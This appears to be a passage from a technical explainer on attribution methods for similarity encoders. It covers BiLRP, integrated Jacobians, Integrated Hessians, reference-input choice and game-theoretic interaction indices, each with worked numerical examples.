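LRP avoids much of this noise for classifiers by redistributing relevance one layer at a time, and BiLRP extends this to pairs. Suppose the backward pass has assigned a relevance R_kk′ to each pair of neurons in some layer, where k is from the network's pass over x and k′ is from its pass over x′. The next step divides R_kk′ among pairs (j, j′) in the layer below.

To do so, Eberle and colleagues replace R_kk′ by a simple local model that depends only on the activations a_j and a_j′ in the layer below:

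$$\hat R_{kk'} = \Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)^+ \Big(\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k'}\Big)^+ c_{kk'}$$

The plus signs stand for ReLU, and the constant c_kk′ makes the product equal R_kk′ at the actual activations. They then apply a Taylor expansion to this model alone, an approach they call deep Taylor decomposition. The reference point comes from lowering the activations until both brackets reach zero, with activations that have a positive weight falling faster by a factor of 1 + γ. At that point the constant term is zero. The single-neuron terms are zero too, because each of them still contains the other bracket. The pair terms give the propagation rule:

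$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})\; a_{j'}\, \rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})\; a_{j'}\, \rho(w_{j'k'})}\, R_{kk'} \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$$

BiLRP's propagation rule is the gamma rule of LRP applied to pairs of neurons instead of single neurons. A pair (j, j′) receives relevance if both neurons are active and they jointly contribute to the activation of a relevant pair in the layer above. The pass starts at the embeddings, where the pair formed by entry m of each embedding receives relevance φ_m(x)φ_m(x′). Pairs of different entries receive zero relevance because the dot product doesn't multiply them.

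For max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several activations, a version of the rule assigns all the relevance to that activation. At the lowest layer, Eberle and colleagues used a separate rule designed for pixel values.

With γ > 0, the two features' shares shrink smoothly to zero as the ReLU approaches the point where it switches off, instead of jumping there. For x = (1, 1.9) and γ = 1, the rule doubles the positive weight in φ₂, so the contributions of the two features become 2 and −0.95. Dividing the output of 0.05 in proportion to these contributions gives shares of about 0.095 and −0.045, compared with 1 and −0.95 for γ = 0. Eberle and colleagues therefore describe BiLRP with γ > 0 as building a "robustified Hessian" layer by layer.

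### Two sets of LRP maps

Applying the pair rule directly is infeasible for large networks, since a layer with 10,000 neurons has 100 million pairs. Factoring the rule avoids this. Its denominator, a sum over all pairs, equals the sum over j multiplied by the sum over j′, so the whole fraction is the product of two ordinary LRP-γ fractions, one for each input.

At the top of the network, R_kk′ is a sum over embedding entries m of a number for x times a number for x′. Because the fractions separate, the same is true one layer down, and so on to the input:

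$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{jm}\, R_{j'm}$$

R_jm is the relevance that plain LRP gives to neuron j when it explains embedding entry m by itself, and h is the number of entries. The complete method then fits into one line:

$$\text{BiLRP}(y, x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\varphi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\varphi_m, x')$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the outer product, a table containing the product of every value in the first heatmap with every value in the second. A user feeds both inputs through the encoder, computes one LRP heatmap per embedding entry for each input, takes the outer product of the two heatmaps for each entry, and adds up the tables. This gives exactly the same result as the pair rule.

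Because of this separation, existing LRP software is enough to implement BiLRP. The two heatmaps for an entry can also come from different networks, so the formula covers dual encoders as well as Siamese ones. Eberle and colleagues add that another attribution method could replace LRP in this formula, but the result would no longer be a deep Taylor decomposition.

### The example with two values of gamma

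Both weights in the entry φ₁ are 1, so the gamma rule scales them equally and γ does not affect how the relevance splits between the two input features. For x = (1, 1) the relevance of 2 splits into (1, 1), and for x′ = (2, 1) the relevance of 3 splits into (2, 1). The outer product of these two vectors gives the pair shares 2, 1, 2 and 1.

The entry φ₂ has one positive and one negative weight, and its shares depend on γ. With γ = 0, its value of 0.5 for x splits into 1 and −0.5, and its value of 1.5 for x′ splits into 2 and −0.5. The pair shares are 1×2 = 2, 1×(−0.5) = −0.5, (−0.5)×2 = −1 and (−0.5)×(−0.5) = 0.25.

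With γ = 1 the positive weight counts double. For x the contributions are 2 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5, so the value of 0.5 splits into

2/1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.667 and −0.5/1.5 × 0.5 ≈ −0.167

For x′ the contributions are 4 and −0.5, which sum to 3.5, so the value of 1.5 splits into

4/3.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.714 and −0.5/3.5 × 1.5 ≈ −0.214

Multiplying these shares and adding those from φ₁ completes both pair matrices:

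| Pair | From φ₁ | From φ₂, γ = 0 | Total, γ = 0 | From φ₂, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x′₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 3.14 |
| x₁ and x′₂ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| x₂ and x′₁ | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.29 | 1.71 |
| x₂ and x′₂ | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Sum | 6 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 6.75 |

Both matrices add up to the score, but they divide it differently among the feature pairs. With γ = 0, the share of (x₁, x′₁) is eight times that of (x₁, x′₂). With γ = 1, it is less than four times as large. As γ grows without limit, the negative weight loses all influence and the four shares approach 2.75, 1, 2 and 1, all positive.

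Eberle and colleagues saw the same pattern on photographs. Low values of γ gave noisy explanations with many negative shares, while high values gave mostly positive shares that were less specific about which parts matched. They thought values in between looked best. A small γ above zero also worked best in their test with digit sequences, where the true matches are known.

Keeping one feature from each input and setting the other two to zero does not settle which matrix is right here. Keeping x₁ and x′₁ gives a score of 4, which equals the share for γ = 0. The other three pairs, in the order of the table, give scores of 1, 2 and 1, and the shares for γ = 1 are closer to all three. The four scores add up to 8, more than the original score of 6.75, because φ₂ is larger when x₂ is absent.

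Studies that use BiLRP choose quite different values of γ. For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues lowered it in steps, from 0.5 in layers 2–10 to 0.25, 0.1 and finally 0 in layers 25–31. For a network they built to compare historical tables, they used 0.5 in every convolutional layer. Kauffmann's team kept the default settings of Zennit, a software library for LRP. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) used the LRP-0 rule (γ = 0), so in a network of ReLU layers its BiLRP is the same as Hessian × Product. Two BiLRP visualizations from different papers may therefore differ because of γ alone.

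### Three propositions

Eberle and colleagues prove three results about the method.

**Conservation.** In a deep ReLU network with zero biases, the pair shares add up to the similarity score. The relevance at the top equals the score, Σ φ_m(x)φ_m(x′), and each layer passes all of it down, as in plain LRP. This holds for every γ, so both matrices in the example add up to 6.75.

When γ = 0, BiLRP gives the same pair matrix as Hessian × Product. For each neuron k, the backward pass contains the ratio of its activation a_k to the sum z_k of its weighted inputs. With γ = 0, this ratio is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, which is the derivative of ReLU. Passing relevance down is then the same as passing derivatives down with the chain rule. With γ > 0, the denominator also contains the extra positive terms, and the ratio moves gradually from 0 towards 1 instead of jumping.

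The relevance of any pair has the form R_jj′ = a_j·a_j′·c_jj′, where c_jj′ is approximately constant for small changes in the activations. This justifies treating c as a fixed number in the local model behind the propagation rule. In the example with γ = 1, the pair of first features has c = 3.14/(1×2) ≈ 1.57. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the pair's relevance by about 12%. Most of this comes from the 10% increase in x₁ itself, since c rises by only 2%, to about 1.60.

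The third proposition is weaker than the other two. It makes the layer-by-layer derivation plausible but does not guarantee that a pair's share is close to the effect of deleting the pair from the inputs.

### Bias terms

Most trained encoders have bias terms, and for them the first proposition no longer applies. Add a bias of 1 to the first entry of the example, so that φ₁(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 1. The embeddings become (3, 0.5) and (4, 1.5), and the score rises to 12.75. If the biases count as contributors and keep their part of the relevance, the features still receive (1, 1) and (2, 1) from φ₁, and the pair shares still add up to 6.75. The missing 6 has three sources:

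| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Features of x with the bias in the second embedding | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Bias in the first embedding with the features of x′ | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Bias with bias | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Some users of BiLRP accept a gap between the score and the sum of its shares. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to transformers, the networks behind most current language models, and found that its shares added up to the score much more closely than those of Hessian × Product. They said the remaining difference came from biases, which they called "unattributable".

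The alternative is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which gives its relevance to the features. In the example, φ₁'s values of 3 and 4 then split into (1.5, 1.5) and (2.67, 1.33), and the pair shares from this entry are 4, 2, 4 and 2. The total is correct again, but almost half of it comes from a constant that would be there for any two inputs. This option can also reverse the sign of every share at a neuron. If the features contribute −0.5 in total and a bias of 1 raises the neuron's value to 0.5, the shares are divided by −0.5.

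Neither choice is clearly better. Summing the pair matrix and comparing the total with the actual similarity score takes one line of code. When the biases are in the denominator, the difference shows how much of the similarity the drawing leaves out.

### Cosine scores

Cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the embeddings, breaks the derivation in a different place. Scaling an input does not change the cosine, so the nearly blank reference (δx, δx′) has the same cosine as the real inputs. The constant term of the Taylor expansion therefore equals the whole score, and nothing is left for the pairs. This matches the earlier result that the Gradient × Input shares of a cosine add up to zero, as do its pair shares.

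The usual fix of treating the two lengths as a constant divisor also works here. Vasileiou and Eberle do something similar inside a transformer. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, also divides by a quantity that depends on the input, and they hold that quantity fixed during the backward pass.

In the example without biases, the lengths are about 2.06 and 3.35, and their product is 6.91. Dividing the shares for γ = 0 by this product gives 0.578, 0.072, 0.145 and 0.181, which add up to the cosine of 0.976.

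Even with the repaired shares, a pair matrix for a cosine shows what two inputs have in common but leaves out features that make them less alike merely by being present in one of them. For example, encoder A from the wheel-and-logo example matches wheels with wheels and logos with logos. If one photograph shows both a wheel and a logo and the other shows only a wheel, their cosine is 0.71. The repaired matrix assigns all of it to the wheel–wheel pair and zero to every pair that includes the logo. Yet removing the logo would raise the cosine to 1, because the logo lengthens the first photograph's embedding in a direction that the other photograph's embedding does not share.

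Kauffmann and colleagues explained dot products, although SimCLR and CLIP were trained with cosine similarity. For a single pair of images, this affects only the scale of the attributions, since the cosine divides every feature pair's share by the same two embedding lengths. It can affect which images are chosen, since a pair may have a high dot product simply because one embedding is long.

### What it costs

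For two inputs with h-dimensional embeddings, BiLRP needs 2h LRP passes, one per embedding entry for each input. With h = 512, that is 1,024 passes, whereas a classifier's heatmap needs one.

The similarity model that Eberle and colleagues built on VGG-16 had a far larger output, because they used the last layer before the classifier without averaging over the image. For photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, that output has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 entries, so explaining one pair would take 16,384 passes. At the 204 LRP explanations per second that an earlier review measured on VGG-16, this would take about 80 seconds.

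Eberle and colleagues cut this down by adding a layer that multiplies the embedding by a random matrix and reduces it to 100 entries. The 200 remaining passes would take about one second. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, and they found the resulting explanations detailed enough. But BiLRP then divides up the projected score, which differs somewhat from the original. If the matrix has normally distributed entries, scaled so that the score is correct on average, and the two embeddings have length one and a cosine of 0.8, the projected score has a standard deviation of about 0.13. A more accurate score requires more dimensions, and therefore more passes.

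The factored form also reduces computation when there are many comparisons. A photograph's LRP maps do not depend on the photograph it is compared with, so a user can compute them once and reuse them. Comparing one photograph with 1,000 others takes 1,001 × h passes, about half of the 2,000 × h needed to recompute the maps for every pair.

Storage also limits the method. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, which take up roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Because this is a lot to store and too many shares for a person to inspect, users pool the pixels into patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each image has 196 patches and the pair matrix has 38,416 entries. Eberle and colleagues pooled over 8 × 8 pixels for the VGG-16 photographs, and the 2023 study of historical sources pooled over 15 × 15.

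If pooling means adding up, a program can sum each LRP map within the patches first and then multiply the small maps, which gives the same result without building the large matrix. Pooling by addition preserves the total, but positive and negative shares within a pair of patches can cancel. A patch pair with a share near zero may therefore contain pixel pairs with large shares of opposite sign.

### How to read the drawing

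A BiLRP result is usually drawn as a bipartite graph, with the two images side by side and each line connecting a patch in one to a patch in the other. Eberle and colleagues draw positive shares of the score in red and negative ones in blue, with more opaque lines for larger shares. If the lines from a logo in one photograph end at the logo in the other, the encoder's similarity score depends on the pair of logos.

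Several lines can start from the same patch, because BiLRP computes a share of the similarity score for every pair of patches and doesn't match patches one to one. Many lines from one eye to a whole face are a valid result, and they mean that the eye's share is spread over many patches of that face.

Kauffmann and colleagues leave out pairs with shares close to zero, and some such cut-off is unavoidable. A drawing with 100 lines shows about 0.3% of the 38,416 patch pairs. Those lines may account for most of the score or only a small part of it, with the rest spread over thousands of pairs that are not drawn. Readers can't tell which from the drawing alone, so a careful report includes the fraction of the score that the visible lines add up to.

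A blue line marks a negative share, which means that two features push some entries of the embedding in opposite directions and that, summed over all entries, this opposition outweighs their agreement. In the example with γ = 0, the entry φ₂ gives x₁ and x′₂ a share of −0.5, because x₁ raises the entry and x′₂ lowers it. Eberle and colleagues read a large amount of blue as a sign that parts of the two images contradict the high score. With a low γ, blue lines can also come from noise, as with the ReLU close to switching, so it helps to check whether they remain after a moderate increase in γ.

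A red line can connect two features that suppress the same entry of the embedding, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Deleting both features may then raise the score. In the example, x₂ and x′₂ both lower φ₂ but receive a positive share of 0.25 from it, and φ₂ contributes 0.75 to the score with them present and 2 without them. A larger γ reduces such shares by weakening all negative contributions, but only editing the actual inputs can show whether a particular red line supports the match.

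## Integrated Jacobians and the choice of a reference input

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, computed a pair matrix differently, by extending integrated gradients to networks with two inputs. Integrated gradients averages a network's derivative along a line from a reference input to the real one. The sum of the resulting matrix's entries has an exact meaning for any differentiable encoder, with or without bias terms. Lucas Möller, publishing as Moeller, and colleagues later generalised the method from Siamese to dual encoders and applied it to CLIP.

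### The four-term difference

For a network with one input, integrated gradients divides up f(a) − f(r), the change in output between the reference r and the input a. A similarity score has two inputs, a and b, and so needs two references, r_a and r_b. The quantity to divide up is the four-term difference:

$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Each of the two subtracted scores compares one input with an uninformative reference. Both include the score between the two references, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once.

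The small encoder with a bias from the BiLRP example shows the effect. Its embedding entries are x₁ + x₂ + 1 and max(0, x₁ − 0.5·x₂), and the inputs a = (1, 1) and b = (2, 1) have a score of 12.75. With (0, 0) as the reference on both sides, the reference's embedding is (1, 0), and the difference is

12.75 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6.75

This is the score of the same encoder without the bias. BiLRP's pair shares also leave out the missing 6 when the biases keep their relevance.

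If g and h are the two encoders (one and the same network in a Siamese encoder), the four terms factor into a single dot product:

$$\big(g(a) - g(r_a)\big) \cdot \big(h(b) - h(r_b)\big)$$

The four-term difference is therefore the similarity score after subtracting the reference's embedding from each real embedding. In the example, this gives (2, 0.5) · (3, 1.5) = 6.75.

### From a double integral to a pair matrix

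The change in a function between two points equals the integral of its derivative along a path between them. Möller and colleagues apply this rule twice. Let D(y) = f(a, y) − f(r_a, y). The four-term difference is D(b) − D(r_b), which is an integral over y. Inside it stands a difference between a and r_a, which is an integral over x:

$$\sum_{i,j} \int_{r_b}^{b} \int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\, \partial y_j}\, dx_i\, dy_j$$

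So far, f can be any differentiable function of two inputs. The next step uses the fact that f is a sum of products g_k(x)·h_k(y) over the embedding entries k. Since g doesn't depend on y and h doesn't depend on x, the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals for each entry:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\, dx_i \int_{r_b}^{b} \frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\, dy_j$$

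This would fail for a cross-encoder, a network that processes both inputs together, because its derivatives for one input depend on the other.

The path for the first input is the straight line x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α running from 0 to 1. The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of derivatives of every embedding entry with respect to every input feature. Averaging it along the line gives the integrated Jacobian:

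$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With J^b defined in the same way for the second input, the share of each pair of features is

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left( \sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj} \right) (b - r_b)_j$$

The product (a − r_a)_i · J^a_ki is the share of embedding entry k that ordinary integrated gradients assigns to feature i. The pair matrix is therefore a sum of outer products of heatmaps, with one outer product per embedding entry, as in BiLRP but with integrated gradients in place of LRP. For each embedding entry, the shares of the features of a add up to g_k(a) − g_k(r_a), so the entries of the pair matrix add up to the four-term difference.

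### Steps, layers and the measurable error

A computer approximates each integral by averaging the derivative at N evenly spaced points. For the entry max(0, x₁ − 0.5·x₂), with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 1), x₁ rises from 0 to 1 along the line and the ReLU switches on halfway, so the true share of x₁ is 0.5. With N = 1, the approximation uses only the derivative at the real input and gives 1. It gives 0.6 with N = 5 and 0.52 with N = 25.

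Because the two integrals are separate, the method needs N points on each line instead of N² combinations. It still takes a lot of computation, since each point requires one backward pass per embedding entry. With 768 entries and N = 50, the two lines together require 76,800 passes, compared with 1,536 for BiLRP.

Möller and colleagues tested the method on sentence transformers, which are Siamese encoders for text. These networks represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a long vector, and summing the shares over the vectors' entries gives one number per pair of tokens. The method can also start from an intermediate layer, treating that layer's activations as the input and drawing the line between the activations for the reference and those for the real sentence.

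The error is easy to measure when the matrix should add up exactly to the score, because it is the difference between the two. Möller and colleagues print one token matrix for two sentences about coffee, which have a score of 0.82. The error there is 0.001 with N = 500, for shares at layer nine. Their averages show how much the error depends on the layer and the model:

| Encoder | Layer | Steps N | Mean error |
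|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| S-MPNet | Shallower layers | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
| RoBERTa-based encoder | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

S-MPNet and the RoBERTa-based encoder are equally deep, but attribution back to the input tokens was possible only for the RoBERTa-based one. Möller and colleagues consider the limit of 2,500 steps a matter of computing power, since the sum must eventually converge.

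Because the method takes so much computation, users tend to choose late layers, where 50 steps are often enough. Moeller and colleagues used 50 steps and the second-last layer of both CLIP encoders. They acknowledge that tokens in late layers carry information from other tokens, which also affects late-layer similarity maps, so a large share for the token "dog" may partly reflect the rest of the caption. A small error in the total doesn't rule this out, and it doesn't verify the individual shares either, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

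### A reference that scores zero

The matrix adds up to f(a, b) only if the other three terms of the difference cancel. Möller and colleagues ensure this by requiring a reference that scores zero against every input, and they make the encoder map that reference to the zero vector. Ordinary encoders give a black image or a row of padding tokens (the filler that brings texts to equal length) a nonzero embedding, as they do any other input.

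Encoders that scale their embeddings to length one cannot meet the condition, because none of their embeddings is zero. If both inputs share one reference, the reference's score with itself is 1. If a and b have a cosine of 0.8 and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the reference, the entries of the matrix add up to 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.6, twice the score they should explain.

**Exact attributions after fine-tuning.** Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding, so the reference's own embedding becomes zero. Because the cosine is undefined for a zero vector, they also replace it with the dot product during training. Subtracting a constant leaves all derivatives unchanged, so the pair matrix of a dot-product encoder stays the same. The score becomes the four-term difference, which lowers it from 12.75 to 6.75 in the earlier example.

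The encoder had not learned to produce useful scores of this kind, so Möller and colleagues trained it for five more epochs on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between the encoders' scores and those ratings, multiplied by 100. The standard encoders had the same additional training, but with ordinary embeddings and cosines.

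| Base model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues call the loss in performance modest, citing 1.7 points for S-MPNet. That figure is for cosine similarity, but the matrix sums to a dot product, for which the loss is 5 points. A user can divide the matrix by the two embedding lengths to get the cosine and its smaller loss, but this again treats the lengths as constants. The loss was much larger for RoBERTa, which had no earlier training on sentence similarity. A more serious problem is that the explanation applies to the adjusted encoder, so someone who wants to know why an existing search engine returned a document gets an exact answer about a different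 model. Möller and colleagues name this as their method's most important limitation.

**Approximate attributions for unmodified encoders.** *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, a 2024 follow-up by the same three researchers, computes the matrix for existing encoders without adjusting them, but gives up the guarantee about the matrix's total. It reports that the approximate shares often agree with the exact ones at deeper layers. Opitz and colleagues, who include Möller, write that the two "correlate sufficiently", which is a weaker claim than agreement on every pair and is little evidence about layers near the input.

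Moeller and colleagues use the approximate version for CLIP, with a black image and a sequence of padding tokens as references. They assume that all three reference terms are close to zero, which can be checked for a given image and caption by running each encoder once more, on its reference. The check matters because any gap the references cause between the sum of the matrix and the score remains however large N becomes. Comparing the sum with the four-term difference instead of the score measures only the integration error, which shrinks as N grows.

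### When the result equals Hessian × Product

In an encoder made of linear layers and ReLUs without biases, the zero input has a zero embedding and is therefore a valid reference. The line from zero to a consists of scaled copies of a, which leave every ReLU in the same state. The Jacobian is therefore the same along the whole line, so averaging it changes nothing and doesn't reduce noise in the derivatives. Each share then depends only on the feature values and derivatives at the real inputs, so the result equals Hessian × Product, and thus BiLRP with γ = 0. For the small encoder without a bias, the shares are again 4, 0.5, 1 and 1.25, and a single integration step computes them exactly.

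Hessian × Product and integrated Jacobians no longer agree when the network has internal biases. An example is a one-entry encoder that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function on which Gradient × Input failed at x = 2. If both inputs equal 2, the score is 1. Hessian × Product attributes 0 to the pair, while integrated Jacobians attribute the full 1. Moeller and colleagues show that Interaction-CAM, an existing method for CLIP, is their method with N = 1 and references set to zero, which they call "the worst possible approximation" to the integral.

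### Integrated Hessians

A related method for networks with one input came earlier. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to itself. The share of feature i is a function of the whole input, so a second round of integrated gradients can divide that share among all the features j. For i ≠ j this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

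where x′ is the reference. The diagonal entries Γ_ii hold what remains of a feature's own share after subtracting its interactions, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′).

The Integrated Hessians paper uses the example of a network that computes XOR, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. When both features are on and the reference is all zeros, integrated gradients attributes zero to each feature, just as it does when both are off. Integrated Hessians assigns the pair a negative interaction. The second derivative at the input is zero because the network's output is flat there, so detecting the interaction requires integrating along the path from the reference.

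To explain a similarity score with Integrated Hessians, a user would join the two inputs into one long input, so pairs of features from the same input would also receive part of the score. For the simplest similarity, f = x₁·x₂ with a zero reference, Integrated Hessians assigns a quarter of the product to each of the four cells, so half goes to the pairs (x₁, x₁) and (x₂, x₂). Integrated Jacobians assigns the entire product to the pair (x₁, x₂), because its double integral moves each input independently from the reference, while Integrated Hessians moves both together. For the small encoder without a bias, the two cross-input blocks of Integrated Hessians are each a quarter of the Hessian × Product matrix. Eberle and colleagues describe Hessian × Product as a reduction of Integrated Hessians, which is accurate for the ranking of cross-input pairs but not for the size of their attributions.

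Integrated Hessians also requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, without retraining. A dot product of two encoders' outputs avoids the problem because its mixed second derivative is a product of two first derivatives.

### How much depends on the reference

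With a black reference image, integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to the black pixels of a black cat. The same problem occurs with pairs of features, because every share A_ij contains the factor (a − r_a)_i. A feature with the same value as the reference therefore has a row of zeros in the pair matrix.

Suppose two identical photographs show a black logo (pixel value 0) on a white background (pixel value 1). The first entry of the encoder's embedding is the darkness of the logo, 1 − x₁, and the second is the brightness of the background, x₂. Both embeddings are (1, 1), and the score is 2. Half of that score comes from the logo.

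| Reference image | Logo–logo | Background–background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All white | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| White logo on black | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With an unmodified encoder, the matrix for the all-black reference adds up to only 1 of the score of 2, which shows that something is missing. Subtracting the reference's embedding hides the problem, because the score becomes 1 and the matrix adds up to it exactly, while the logo's share is still zero. In this example, only the photograph's own negative gives both matches proper credit, and nobody would choose that as a general-purpose blank image.

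Requiring a reference with a zero embedding doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In the small encoder without a bias, the inputs (−1, 1) and (0, 0) both have the embedding (0, 0). Negative inputs are normal for image networks, because pixel values are usually shifted to a mean of zero. With (−1, 1) as the reference on both sides, x₂ doesn't change between reference and input, so the pair (x₁, x′₁) receives the entire 6.75. With (0, 0), it receives 4. Both matrices satisfy every condition Möller and colleagues set, and both add up to the score. Their 2023 claim that the shares are "provably correct" holds for the total, but not for the division among pairs. Moeller and colleagues are more careful about CLIP and write that their attributions shouldn't be regarded as guaranteed to be faithful.

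One reply is that the reference is part of the question. Asking why two photographs are more similar than two black images is different from asking why they are more similar than two white ones, so the answers should differ. This justifies the mathematics, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the logo matters choose between the two questions. The blind spot is less of a problem for text encoders, because no ordinary word is the same as a padding token. Attributing to late layers also reduces it, because the vector for a black patch then contains information from its surroundings and will rarely equal the vector from an all-black image.

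A more practical remedy is to use several references. Janizek and colleagues average over inputs from the training set because a single good reference is hard to choose. Averaging the all-black and all-white matrices above gives the logo and the background 0.5 each, which makes them equally important again but still accounts for only half of the score. When the suspicion is about a particular feature, such as a dark logo, comparing the matrices from a light and a dark reference shows more than averaging them.

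Methods without an explicit reference image also require a similar choice. In BiLRP, γ determines the reference point at each layer. *SmoothHess* (2023) measures interactions after smoothing the network's function with Gaussian noise, and the user chooses how wide a neighbourhood around the input to consider. Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives the one true explanation of a score, and they recommend treating the results of different methods as independent pieces of evidence. Two matrices from the same method with different references are not independent in this sense, but a match that appears in only one of them needs testing on edited inputs before anyone relies on it.

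## Interaction scores computed by masking parts of both inputs

BiLRP and integrated Jacobians need an encoder's activations or derivatives. Another approach hides parts of both inputs, records the similarity score, and repeats this thousands of times with different parts hidden. It uses no gradients, so it also works on a model that a user can only query. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to CLIP and similar dual encoders. Its method, FIxLIP, takes its definitions from cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player contributes to what a group achieves.

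### One patch and one word

The players in this game are the patches of the image and the words of the caption. A coalition M is a set of players that stay visible while the rest are masked, and its payoff ν(M) is the resulting similarity score.

With a single patch, which shows a dog, and the single word "dog", there are four coalitions. Suppose the model gives them these scores:

| Visible | Score |
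|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 |
| Patch only | 0.18 |
| Word only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The patch alone adds 0.03 to the score of the empty input, and the word alone adds 0.05. Together they add 0.15, so 0.07 of the score appears only when both are visible:

0.30 − 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.07

This is the four-term difference with the masked inputs as references. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) trace its use as a measure of interaction to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who averaged it over all coalitions of the remaining players.

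### More than two players

With more patches and words, the interaction between players i and j depends on which of the others are visible. For a set T of other visible players it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = \nu(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu(T)$$

The interaction indices differ in how they average this quantity over T. They extend two measures for single players, the better known of which is the Shapley value:

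$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n players. With these weights, the Shapley value is a player's average added payoff over every order in which the players could join. In the dog example, the patch adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.065. The word's Shapley value is 0.085, and the two add up to the full rise of 0.15.

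The Shapley interaction index does the same for pairs. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give it in a form that reads as follows for two players:

$$I_{ij}^{\text{Shapley}} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

The interaction index for features i and j equals the Shapley value of i when j is always visible minus the Shapley value of i when j is always masked. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) lists this property among the index's axioms.

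The weighted Banzhaf interaction index instead assumes that each of the other players is visible with probability p, independently of the rest:

$$I_{ij}^{(p)} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} p^{|T|}(1-p)^{n-2-|T|}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

When p = 0.5, every T has the same weight, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf interaction index. In the game with one patch and one word, T can only be the empty set. Its weight is 1 in both formulas, so both indices equal 0.07.

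The interaction between two features can depend on whether a third is visible. Suppose an image has two patches, one showing a dog's head and the other its body, and the score is 1 if the word "dog" and at least one patch are visible, and 0 otherwise. The word and the head have an interaction of 1 when the body is masked, but 0 when it is visible, because the word then already has a match. The head and the body have an interaction of −1 when the word is visible, because either patch makes the other unnecessary.

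| Pair | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and head | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Word and body | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Head and body | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

A match that occurs twice in the image therefore gets a low score at high p, because when one copy is masked, the other is usually still visible. A logo printed in two corners of a photograph could look less important than a logo printed once, although the model relies on it just as much.

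Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley interaction index is the average of the weighted Banzhaf index over all values of p between 0 and 1. It therefore gives every level of masking, from almost blank inputs to almost complete ones, the same total weight.

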